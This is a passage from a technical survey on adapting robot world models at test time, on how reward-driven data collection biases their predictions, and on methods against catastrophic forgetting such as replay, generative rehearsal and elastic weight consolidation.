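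AdaJEPA did much worse on the eight changes used to test JEPA-TTT. Zhang and colleagues replaced its goal image with their reward head, and it scored 0.297, only slightly above the frozen model's 0.267. With its encoder frozen, it scored almost the same, 0.299. Drift probably did little harm because the updates were small and lasted only one episode, but that was also too little for the model to learn the new dynamics.

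Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, leave all the pretrained weights untouched. They place small trainable networks before and after the predictor, each of which adds a correction:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t + r_{\text{in}}(z_t), \qquad \tilde z_{t+1} = \hat z_{t+1} + r_{\text{out}}(\hat z_{t+1})$$

Another small network corrects the action, since a worn motor may respond differently to the same command. The corrections start at or near zero, so each episode begins with essentially the original model. Together, the additions have about 99,500 parameters, compared with the 3.7 to 9.9 million that AdaJEPA updates in the same models.

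The method averaged a 65.0% success rate over 21 test conditions, compared with 49.2% for the frozen model and 63.4% and 68.2% for two versions of AdaJEPA. It did best when the physics changed a lot. In a maze with 50 times the usual damping, it succeeded in 66.0% of trials, compared with 59.2% for the better AdaJEPA version. It didn't help when a block had turned red, where success went from 14.0% to 12.8%. An adapter after the encoder can't restore information the encoder has lost. On a robot-arm task with a different world model, the average gain was 1.3 points, which is within the noise.

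Latent states can change even if the pretrained weights don't. The first correction applies to every encoded image, including the training targets and the goal picture. This is harmless with a goal picture, which receives the same correction, but a fixed reward head would receive altered latent states. To add such a head, a designer would have to omit the first correction or connect the head to the uncorrected states.

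| Design | What learns | What stays fixed | Kept after an episode? | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-TTT | Dynamics predictor | Encoder, reward head | Yes | Visual change, changed goals, return to old dynamics |
| Space robots | Memory, latent-state predictor, policy | Weights of encoder and reward head | Yes | Visual change (no cameras), changed goals, return to old dynamics |
| AdaJEPA | Last layers of encoder and predictor | All other layers | No | Dynamics that change during an episode |
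| Sandwich-Residuals | Small added networks | All pretrained weights | No | Learned rewards, dynamics that change during an episode |

Both AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals can take a new goal image in every episode. Each episode starts from the original model, so they can also handle a return to the old dynamics between episodes. However, they must relearn a permanent change, such as a worn gripper, in every episode.

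### What to keep between episodes

It may seem odd that persistence was essential for JEPA-TTT when AdaJEPA does well without it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, offer a good explanation. They repeatedly put a simulated block-pushing task back into the same state, tried nine different actions and compared each forecast with the true result. This let them split the error into an offset $b$, which is the same for every action, and a remainder $d(a)$, which depends on the action. If $z^+(a)$ is the true outcome and $g$ the latent state of the goal picture, the planner's distance to the goal is

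$$\|\hat z(a) - g\| = \|z^+(a) + b + d(a) - g\| = \|z^+(a) + d(a) - (g - b)\|$$

The offset therefore has the same effect as moving the goal to $g - b$. The planner steers there and stops, because its forecasts place it at $g$.

AdaJEPA mostly corrects this offset. Niu and colleagues added to the frozen model only the part of its correction that was the same for all actions, and recovered 91% of the planning gain. But much of the offset is specific to each episode. Reusing the correction from the previous episode lowered success by 25.7 points compared with fitting a new one.

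Correcting the action-dependent error takes many episodes, because a robot sees the result of only one action in each situation. In JEPA-TTT's tests, the change to the effects of actions stayed the same throughout a deployment, which is probably why persistence helped so much. JEPA-TTT also updates on the whole buffer, so it is less likely to overfit to the latest episode.

Niu and colleagues combine both approaches. A fast learner updates the last block of the predictor and resets after each episode, while a slow adapter trains on all past episodes and persists. On a block shape absent from pretraining, the combination succeeded in 77.3% of trials, while the fast learner alone succeeded in 48.7% and the slow adapter alone in 55.3%. The encoder stays frozen, so this design should also work with a fixed reward head, although the tests used goal images.

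Lower prediction error doesn't always mean better control. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) hid a weight inside a box that a robot arm had to push straight. The frozen model never succeeded, but after three practice episodes with adapters, the physical robot succeeded in 90% of trials. In simulation, they also trained an adapter on the ordinary box. It reduced prediction error on the weighted box nearly as much as the adapter trained on that box, but it succeeded in only 6% of trials, compared with 72%. The 83% fall in JEPA-TTT's prediction error would therefore be weak evidence of better control without the planning scores.

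After Suliga and colleagues removed the added weight, the adapted model succeeded in 54% of trials and the frozen one in 85.3%. An advantage of an adapter is that the robot can switch it off, provided it detects that the old conditions have returned.

A world model can also adapt in deployment without any change to its weights. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models in many simulated environments with different rules. Each model receives a set of observed transitions as input and must infer the current rules from them. To adapt the model to a new environment, the user supplies transitions from that environment. With 256 transitions as context, the gain in accuracy was 34.5 percentage points greater with the largest training budget than with the smallest in one environment, and 75.7 points greater in the other. Again, better prediction did not guarantee better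 navigation.

The parameters of such a model don't change during deployment, so reward can't influence them then. However, these environments were very simple, and the transitions came from random actions. A working household robot's transitions would come from its own attempts to earn points.

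## What a reward-seeking policy lets the model see

Even if engineers block every reward gradient, draw the training batches at random and give the world model no task label, the kitchen robot still decides where to drive, and it drives towards mugs. After a year, its replay buffer holds a lot of data from the kitchen and very little from the living room. How much this imbalance matters depends on whether the model can represent the environment accurately and whether it receives all the information relevant to the outcome.

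### Where there is data, the policy drops out

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of training examples in which the policy $\pi$ meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$. If the loss is the negative log-probability of what happened, its average splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\Big[\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\hat p_\psi(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

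The entropy $H$ is the randomness of the world, which training can't reduce. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and is zero only when the two are identical. A model with enough capacity can bring every divergence to zero at once, which minimises the sum whatever the shares are. Two policies that both try an action in some situation therefore lead to the same forecast for that action there. If a policy never tries the action, $d^\pi$ is zero and the loss doesn't constrain the forecast.

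With finite data, the policy also affects accuracy, because it determines how often each action is tried. If a grasp works 90% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 attempts will typically be off by 0.3 percentage points, and one from ten attempts by 9.5. But reward doesn't bias either estimate.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a more exact version. In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input still leads to the same outcomes. A change of policy has this effect when physics stays the same and the model sees the full situation. If some setting of the parameters matches the truth, ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the old data is optimal up to a constant factor, so no clever reweighting can do much better. After $n$ examples, the excess loss on the new inputs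 is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much information the training inputs provide about each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much each parameter matters on the new inputs. For example, a model might have one friction value for the kitchen tiles and another for the living-room carpet. If the mug-collecting robot trained 90% on tiles and must now divide its time equally, the trace is $0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 \approx 5.6$. Equal training would have given 2, so the robot needs about 2.8 times as much data as it would have with equal training to reach the same accuracy. If it had never visited the carpet, the trace would be infinite.

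### One friction value for two floors

The result no longer holds if the model can't represent the truth. Suppose the model has a single friction value $\mu$ for the whole house, while the tiles have a friction of 0.2 and the carpet 0.8. If the robot spends a share $q$ of its time on the tiles, training on squared error minimises

$$q\,(\mu - 0.2)^2 + (1-q)\,(\mu - 0.8)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = 0.2\,q + 0.8\,(1-q)$$

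| Robot | Time on tiles | Learned friction | Squared error on its own data | Squared error on equal visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders equally | 50% | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Collects mugs | 90% | 0.26 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Waters plants | 10% | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.148 |

The mug collector and the plant waterer differ only in their rewards, but their models predict different sliding distances on the same floor. A robot that locks its wheels at one metre per second slides 25 cm on the tiles. The mug collector's model predicts 20 cm and the plant waterer's predicts 7 cm. More driving won't help, because each estimate will only converge more closely on the wrong distance.

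The robots with skewed data also have the lowest prediction errors on their own data, so an engineer who monitors those errors in deployment would prefer their models to the wanderer's.

Counting every carpet example nine times would bring the mug collector's estimate back to 0.5. Ge and colleagues show that when none of a model's possible parameter settings match the truth, ordinary training is no longer optimal, and reweighting towards the new inputs is optimal in certain worst cases. But this requires knowing the new inputs in advance, and 0.5 is still wrong for both floors. Giving the model a second friction value would be better.

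### Causes that the model can't see

Even unlimited capacity doesn't help if the policy acts on information that the model lacks. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each half the time. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The model predicts the reward from the actions alone, "visit forest" and "hug".

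An agent that hugs without looking would receive an average reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. But the agent that collected the data had learned to look. Suppose it hugged 95% of teddies and 5% of grizzlies. Then 95% of the hugs in the data involved teddies, and the model predicts an average reward of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 0.93$ for hugging. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Staying is the right choice, since even the best behaviour in the forest averages only 0.5, but a planner that uses this model will go to the forest.

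The model has learned what usually accompanies a hug, but planning requires knowing what a hug would cause. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model could learn from records that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

This can't happen within a single step if the agent's policy takes only the latent state as input, because the policy then has no information that the dynamics predictor lacks. It can happen when the data come from people, who see more than the robot's latent state contains. It can also happen in models that predict the result of several actions without representing what the agent observes in between, and Rezende and colleagues count MuZero among these.

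Their remedy is to give the model a variable $z$ through which the agent's information passes on its way to the action, and then to average over it:

$$p\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid z, a)$$

$\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action is set from outside, regardless of what the agent has seen. In the forest, $z$ could be the action the agent intends, with a 5% chance that it does the other one by mistake. Because the data includes these slips, the model can learn that a hug is worth 1 when the agent meant to hug and −0.5 when it meant to run. Averaging the two gives the correct 0.25. The formula works only if every action sometimes follows every intention, so it can't recover the answer from the data of an agent that never slips.

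### Predictions that the agent's own actions make true

A forecast can also determine what evidence the agent collects about it. Suppose the robot's usual grip succeeds with 70% of wine glasses. Its model predicts that gripping the stem would work only 30% of the time, when the true rate is 90%. If the robot always chooses the grip with the higher predicted success rate, it never tries the stem and never corrects the mistake. If the model had instead overrated a bad grip, the robot would have tried it, dropped some glasses and corrected the estimate. Seeking reward therefore corrects overestimates much faster than underestimates. The robot-arm models that Xu and colleagues studied erred towards optimism, but they were trained on fixed sets of recordings, with no chance to test the actions they overrated.

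Economists call the wine-glass situation a self-confirming equilibrium: the agent's beliefs fit everything it observes and are wrong only about what it doesn't try. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) adds the case in which no belief available to the agent is correct. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data that those actions produce. The friction example meets the second condition, and it also meets the first when a planner uses the friction estimate to choose routes.

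Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each student performs twice, and the two scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's comments have no effect. The instructor's model leaves out regression to the mean. Praised students start 0.8 above average and fall by 0.8, while criticised students rise by 0.8, so criticism seems to improve scores by 1.6 more than praise does. The instructor then starts to criticise some good performances too, held back only by the embarrassment of being unfair. If that embarrassment lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the student's score, the process settles with 81% of performances criticised, and the apparent advantage of criticism grows to about 1.8. The instructor keeps using both praise and criticism but never discovers that neither has an effect.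 They point out that with a misspecified model, an agent's beliefs can depend on its own actions even if it never stops experimenting.

A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. If the robot expects a guest to pull a mug away, it may grab quickly, which makes the guest pull it away. A model that takes the robot's action as input would be right to predict that a quick grab makes the guest pull away, and any mistake would be about the slow approach, which the robot hasn't tried. A model without that input would conclude that the guest is possessive about mugs. Likewise, "the counter will be clear by evening" is a good forecast only while the robot keeps clearing the counter. If a planner relied on that forecast and left the robot on its charger, the forecast would be wrong.

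Ordinary training gives a world model no incentive to steer events towards its own forecasts. It computes the gradient with the recorded experience held fixed, so the gradient leaves out the effect of $\psi$ on $d^\pi$. Engineers could create such an incentive by keeping whichever checkpoint had the lowest prediction error in deployment, since a robot that stays in a few familiar rooms is easy to predict.

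### What agents with blocked gradients show

Keller and colleagues blocked all reward gradients during pretraining, so their comparison of 24 exploration bonuses gives an idea of how much the choice of data can matter. Many agents came close to the reward-trained one at body control, but in Craftax, after 5 million steps, results ranged from no better than random exploration to 51% for the best agent. A simple body can try most of its movements in a million steps, whereas a Craftax agent that doesn't gather wood and stone will never see what a stone pickaxe does.

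These scores depend on the whole agent, though, including a reward head trained on the same experience. If that experience contains no pickaxes, the head can't learn to predict reward for them, however good the dynamics predictor is. The reward-trained agent also had both data collected in pursuit of the task and reward gradients in its world model, so the gap to 51% doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

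Keller and colleagues then let the pretrained agents adapt to Craftax's reward with newly initialised task heads. The best of them had a bonus called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match it, roughly six times as many. But pretraining took 5 million steps, more than it saved on this one task. If it saved as many steps on every later task, the total saving would exceed those 5 million steps by the second task.

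This adaptation phase can't show whether reward helped through the data or through the gradients. When the agents began to collect task-directed experience, Keller and colleagues also let gradients from the reward head reach the world model and added a value loss that trains the world model. Separating the two effects would require four versions of the agent, one for each combination of task-directed or exploratory data with allowed or blocked gradients.

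Another of their results does suggest that a committed policy can limit the data its world model learns from. Before adaptation, the task policy trained in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's immediate score but made it adapt worse, and 500,000 made adaptation much worse. Keller and colleagues think the policy became tied to what the model had already learned. On a simulated walker, more training in imagination improved both the immediate score and adaptation.

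Exploring without a task reward leaves gaps too. In a simulated kitchen where the agents practised near a kettle, one exploration bonus led to an agent that could open the microwave every time. None of the 24 bonuses produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one produced an agent that could operate the bottom burner, which it did in 20% of attempts.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* examines these gaps in a model trained on 200 simulated tasks. The model's errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse, especially at the edges of the region the agents had visited. In an unfamiliar maze, for instance, the encoder and decoder could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training set.

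A world model finetuned on narrow data can sometimes still predict outcomes outside that data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot world model that was finetuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target or drifting away after contact. The evidence is a set of example videos, which show that the model can generate failures but not how often it does so when an action would really fail. Xu and colleagues did measure this. Their automatic measure classed 13 of 15 forecasts for failing actions as successes, but a majority of human raters did so for only 8, so the automatic measure probably overstated the problem. After training on altered actions, the count fell to 6 by the automatic measure and 0 by the human raters.

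### Broader data and its price

One remedy, sampling the existing data more evenly, needs no extra resources. In the 200-task dataset, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the video frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Sampling each task equally, instead of each frame, reduced all three warning signals for bad forecasts used in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. By Ge and colleagues' theorem, this shouldn't help much if the model can match the truth. The improvement therefore suggests that large networks in practice behave partly like the model with one friction value. Resampling can't help with a room the robot has never entered.

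For that, the robot needs new experience, and Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, worked out where to collect it. Their bound concerns *regret*, the reward that an agent loses by following the policy $\hat\pi$ that looks best in its model instead of the truly best policy $\pi^*$. Let $\epsilon(z,a)$ be the total variation distance between forecast and truth, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For rewards between 0 and 1,

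$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\epsilon] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\epsilon]\Big]$$

So the model has to be accurate both where its favourite policy goes and where the best policy would go. A reward-seeking robot gathers data only on the favourite, which is why the mistake about wine-glass stems can last. During reward-free training, nobody knows either policy. Rigter and colleagues therefore replace both terms with the error along the path of an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors, which gives a bound for every possible reward function:

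$$\text{regret} \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{expl}}}[\epsilon]$$

The bound is too loose to certify a robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the average error by 39,600, while the largest possible total reward is 100, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below 0.0025. It also assumes that the latent state keeps all relevant information and that the agent can find the best policy in its model.

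The WAKER algorithm uses the bound to guide its choice of training environments. It estimates the error $e_i$ in each environment from the disagreement between several copies of the dynamics predictor. For 20% of episodes it picks an environment at random, and for the rest it picks environment $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(e_i/\eta)$, where a smaller $\eta$ concentrates the choice on the largest errors. In a task that involved sorting coloured blocks, WAKER's average score in the worst tenth of environments was 0.71, compared with 0.40 for uniform sampling and 0.24 for always using the hardest environment. When the agent explored at random within each environment, the scores were close to zero with or without WAKER. The method also needs several environments to choose from, which are available in a simulator but not to a robot in one household.

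A deployed robot can instead rehearse its old recordings. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) pretrained two world models without reward labels, one on 10,000 trajectories of simulated body control and the other on 50,000 trajectories of robot-arm tasks. They then finetuned the matching model as an agent learned each task. On many tasks, finetuning on the new experience alone failed to speed up learning. The world model's finetuning loss contained no reward term, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the old and new data. An agent that can't yet reach any reward collects narrow experience, and finetuning on it makes the model forget the rest of what it learned. The agent's imagined rollouts also start from situations in that narrow experience, so they rarely include anything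 promising.

Their remedy is to search the old data for trajectories whose opening image resembles the current task's and mix them into training. A second policy, which imitates the retrieved trajectories, also takes control for random stretches of some episodes. Across 72 tasks, with 150,000 steps each, the full method's total score was nearly double that of agents trained from scratch. Pretraining without these additions showed promise on a walking task, where curious agents had collected varied data, but not on robot-arm tasks, where the data was narrower.

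Rehearsal reduces the influence of reward but doesn't remove it. If half of each batch came from the wandering robot's data, the mug collector's friction estimate would rise from 0.26 to 0.38. Earlier rewards can also influence old recordings. Zhao and colleagues' robot-arm data had no reward labels, but they came from reward-trained agents with noise added to their actions. If the household replaces its carpet, rehearsal will also keep training the model on data from the old one.

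The remaining option is a separate exploration policy that controls the robot for part of the day. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* turns its warning signals into an exploration bonus. The agent imagines several candidate trajectories and carries out the one with the least trustworthy forecast. Fifty real trajectories adapted the model to an unfamiliar environment nearly as well as data collected by people. Exploration helps much more when the model lacks data than when it lacks capacity. If the mug collector spent a tenth of its time exploring, split equally between the floors, its single friction value would rise only from 0.26 to 0.28. But a robot that had no data from the carpet would get its first.

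Exploration takes working time, and some of the most useful experiments are deliberate failures. Xu and colleagues compared two sources of failures in simulation, using equal numbers of each and the same successful examples. Failures from the robot's own policy widened the gap between the model's scores for successful and failing actions from 0.003 to only 0.014. The gap widened to 0.124 with deliberately spoiled versions of successful attempts, which used mistakes from *MiraBench* such as releasing an object too early. The spoiled attempts match the originals up to the moment of the mistake, which probably makes it easier to learn what the action changed. However, the two sets also differed in their kinds of failure.

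Xu and colleagues tried to repair the physical arm's model by training it on 90 failed attempts at moving a cup, but this had no clear benefit when the arm later had to pick up a cube. In the main simulated test, a longer training run also raised the share of successful actions that the model wrongly scored as failures from 31% to 38%. In another simulator, where the same network chose the robot's actions, training on spoiled grasps cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training recovered most of that loss, but it would not undo the physical damage from failed attempts, such as cups dropped and broken in a real kitchen.

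## Catastrophic forgetting when the world model keeps updating

Catastrophic forgetting can erase what a world model learned in the reward-free stage, even if nothing in the new data contradicts it. Reward affects what the model forgets because it determines where the robot goes and therefore what new data the model trains on. If two robots start with identical world models, but one is rewarded for collecting mugs and the other for watering plants, their models will forget different things, and that difference is reward contamination.

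### How new data overwrites old predictions

Even a model with only two weights can forget. Suppose the household replaces its gas cooker with an induction hob, and the model forecasts how many degrees a pan warms in ten seconds:

$$\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 whenever a hob is on, and $x_2$ is 1 only when that hob is induction. Gas warms the pan by 3 degrees and induction by 5. The old kitchen had only gas, so the model learned $w_1 = 3$ and left $w_2$ at 0.

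In the new kitchen both inputs are 1, and the forecast of 3 degrees is 2 too low. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training raises each by 1. The model now correctly forecasts 5 degrees for induction, but 4 for gas. Weights of 3 and 2 would have been right for both hobs, but the induction data doesn't favor them, because any two weights that add up to 5 fit it.

The same thing happens in large networks. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a new example, and its forecast for that example is off by $e$, an old forecast changes by about

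$$\Delta \hat y_{\text{old}} \approx -2\eta\, e\; \nabla \hat y_{\text{new}} \cdot \nabla \hat y_{\text{old}}$$

The old forecast stays the same only if the two gradients don't overlap. In the kitchen example, the gradient is $(1,1)$ for induction and $(1,0)$ for gas, so the gas forecast moves half as far as the induction forecast. Overlap can also help. If the household had bought a heavier pan, which warms more slowly on any hob, practice on one hob would have improved the forecast for the other.

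*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship between forgetting and task similarity as still unquantified in reinforcement learning. Quantifying it would help predict how much forgetting a given change will cause.

### Replay with limited storage

Mixing old gas recordings into the training batches solves the problem, since only weights of 3 and 2 fit both hobs. The difficulty is deciding what to keep once storage is full. The usual buffer discards the oldest recordings first, which are the ones that protect against forgetting.

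Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, changed how DreamerV2 chooses which trajectories to keep in its replay buffer. Their version, Continual-Dreamer, uses *reservoir sampling*. Once the buffer is full with $n$ trajectories, the agent's $t$-th trajectory enters with probability $n/t$ and replaces a random old one, so every trajectory so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. On sequences of small dungeon puzzles, this reliably reduced forgetting. Enlarging the buffer also reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the harder new puzzles.

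Some of their other results suggest that replay doesn't need to use reward. Sampling high-reward episodes more often worked no better than sampling at random, and it can distort forecasts. They also tried a version whose world model learned only to reconstruct images, without the losses for reward and the end of the episode. Its average score on eight puzzles was 0.39, compared with 0.28 with all the losses. The five runs varied too much to call this an improvement, but there was no sign that removing the losses lowered the score.

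Old experience in the replay buffer can interfere with learning when the goal changes. Kessler and colleagues moved the goal in a four-room maze and changed nothing else. In nearly every run, the agent solved only one of the two versions, because the buffer contained rewards for both goals. The old transitions were still correct because the maze's layout was the same. A world model that trains only on transitions can therefore keep using them, and an engineer can relabel or discard the rewards.

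*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to DreamerV3 with a small, fixed memory. Half of the memory holds the latest experience, and the other half holds a reservoir sample of 512-step chunks from all experience so far. The memory stores about 524,000 images in total, which at 64 by 64 pixels would take roughly 6 gigabytes uncompressed. Ordinary DreamerV3 received the same amount of memory but used all of it for recent experience. Each agent learned six Atari games in turn, with about 1.5 million frames per game, so ordinary DreamerV3 had overwritten all its data from the previous game roughly a third of the way into the next.

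Forgetting here is the drop in score between the end of training on a game and the end of the whole sequence of games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches an ARROW agent trained on that game alone.

| Six Atari games, median of five runs | ARROW | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 0.115 | 2.263 |
| Forward transfer (effect of earlier games on learning a new one) | −0.190 | 0.612 |
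| Average score on all games at the end | 0.553 | −0.029 |

DreamerV3 could lose more than 1 because it had done far better than the reference on some games. With the games in reverse order, forgetting was 0.264 for ARROW and 0.893 for DreamerV3, so the twenty-fold difference in the table is partly due to the order of the games. ARROW's advantage also depends on how different the tasks are. On six variants of one platform game, DreamerV3 again forgot more, but in the default order it finished with a higher average score, 0.847 against ARROW's 0.672.

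In the Atari games, giving the reservoir a larger share of the memory tended to reduce forgetting but slow the learning of new games. These differences were no larger than those between runs, so the exact split matters less than having a reservoir at all.

A reservoir becomes less effective at keeping a world model reward-agnostic the longer the robot works, because it samples evenly from all the robot's experience and the reward-free stage is a shrinking share of it. After one month of reward-free learning and a year of work, the reward-free month makes up a thirteenth of the reservoir. After ten years of work, it makes up less than 1%. Kessler and colleagues found that a reservoir no longer prevented an agent from forgetting a short task when the next task was six times as long.

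The obvious remedy is to keep the original reward-free data in a separate store that new experience can't overwrite, and to draw a fixed share $\rho$ of every batch from it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}\big[\ell_{\text{pred}}\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reward-free}}\big[\ell_{\text{pred}}\big]$$

With $\rho$ at a quarter, data from the wandering month would have the same influence after ten years as after one. It would anchor the model to experience that no task reward had selected, but only for things the robot met during that month. Neither Continual-Dreamer nor ARROW has such a store. Both fill the buffer with ordinary task experience, and ARROW also trains its world model on a reward loss.

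### Generated experience

Sometimes a robot can't keep its old recordings. A hospital may forbid it, or the manufacturer may not want to ship its training data with every unit. The robot can instead keep a model that generates similar recordings.

*Predictive Experience Replay for Continual Visual Control and Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that saves frozen copies of the world model and policy after each task, along with a network that generates opening images. To rehearse an old task, the method generates an opening image and runs the old policy inside the old world model. The resulting images, actions and predicted rewards are added to the new training data. This protects old skills but fits a reward-agnostic design poorly, because the rehearsed actions come from a policy trained on reward, and the world model trains on the predicted rewards and receives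 a task label. The rehearsals were so narrow that the reward predictor became unreliable, and the researchers had to add random actions to broaden them.

DRAGO, from Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps reward further away. It assumes that physics stays the same while the tasks change. A generator $G$ produces pairs of situations and actions that resemble earlier ones, and a frozen copy of the old dynamics predictor, $T_{\text{old}}$, supplies the outcomes. The new predictor $T$ trains on both real and generated examples:

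$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\big\|s' - T(s,a)\big\|^2 + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{(\hat s,\hat a)\sim G}\,\big\|T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a) - T(\hat s,\hat a)\big\|^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much rehearsal counts. If the old predictor was wrong about something, rehearsal preserves the mistake.

DRAGO also sends the agent back to places it used to know. A second policy, which Sun and colleagues call the reviewer, earns a bonus that depends on the prediction errors of the old and new models. Written in terms of those errors, $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$, their formula simplifies to

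$$r = \frac{1}{1+e_{\text{old}}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+e_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. In a room where the old model is perfect and the new one has an error of 1, the reviewer earns 0.5 per step. Once the new model has relearned the room, the reviewer no longer earns a bonus for staying. Unlike generated snapshots, real visits also show how the rooms connect.

In a grid world with one task in each of four rooms, a model given ordinary continual training was accurate in little more than the current room, while DRAGO's model kept most of what it had learned. Sun and colleagues also gave simulated walking and running robots 20 episodes to learn new combinations of old movements. DRAGO scored highest on six of the eight tests.

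DRAGO keeps gradients from the reward and value heads out of its world model, and it starts new heads for each task. The ordinary agent in the comparison trained its world model on task reward, so some of DRAGO's advantage may come from blocking these gradients. The reviewer's bonus also ignores task reward. If the frozen model came from a reward-free stage, this bonus would keep drawing the robot back to what it explored during that stage.

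The generator is the weak point, because it must learn each new task's data while rehearsing on its own output. If half of its training data came from the latest task, the share that traces back to the reward-free stage would fall to half after one task, a quarter after two and about 3% after five. Sun and colleagues also warn that the generator's memory may become "blurry" as tasks accumulate, though their task sequences were too short to show this. Keeping a second generator, trained only on the reward-free stage and then frozen, would avoid both problems for that stage.

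### Penalties on changing the weights

A designer can also protect old knowledge without any old data, real or generated, by making important weights hard to change. The best-known method is *elastic weight consolidation*, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). In the form that *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives, with the symbols adapted to a world model, the loss is

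$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\psi) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\psi_i - \psi_i^{*}\big)^2$$

Here $\psi_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old training, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the old predictions depend on that weight. One can estimate $F_i$ by averaging the squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to weight $i$ over a sample of old data. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more.

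In the hob example, $x_2$ was always 0 in the old kitchen, so $F_2$ is 0. With measurement noise of variance 1, $F_1$ is 1. The loss becomes

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 5)^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}(w_1 - 3)^2$$

Its minimum is at $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 2$, which gives the correct forecast for both hobs. If the penalty treated both weights alike, with $\kappa = 2$, they would settle at about 3.67 and 0.67, and the model would wrongly forecast 3.67 degrees for gas and 4.33 for induction. Kessler and colleagues tried such an equal penalty on DreamerV2, and it performed poorly. They suspect it made the agent too rigid to learn the later puzzles.

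Elastic weight consolidation can restrict weights unnecessarily because it estimates each weight's importance separately. If the old data constrained only the sum of two weights, the penalty would still hold both in place, even though they could safely move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Results with world models have been uneven. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the method did slightly better than DRAGO on two tasks with the walking robot. But when a running robot had to switch from jumping to running backwards, the method scored 30, compared with 332 for DRAGO and 45 for an agent trained from scratch.

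For keeping a model reward-agnostic, the penalty has an advantage over replay, because an engineer can compute $F$ and $\psi^{*}$ once, at the end of the reward-free stage and from the prediction loss alone, and then delete the data. The penalty will always pull the weights towards the reward-free model, whether they moved because of a reward gradient or a year of experience with mugs. Normally, however, the method adds a new penalty after each task, with importance measured on that task's experience, which would gradually make the weights that matter for mugs harder to change.

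### A shallow model with exact updates

The model in the hob example forgot because it took gradient steps on new data alone. For a model that is linear in its weights, a formula gives the best weights for all the data so far, so gradient steps are unnecessary. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built an agent on this principle in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*.

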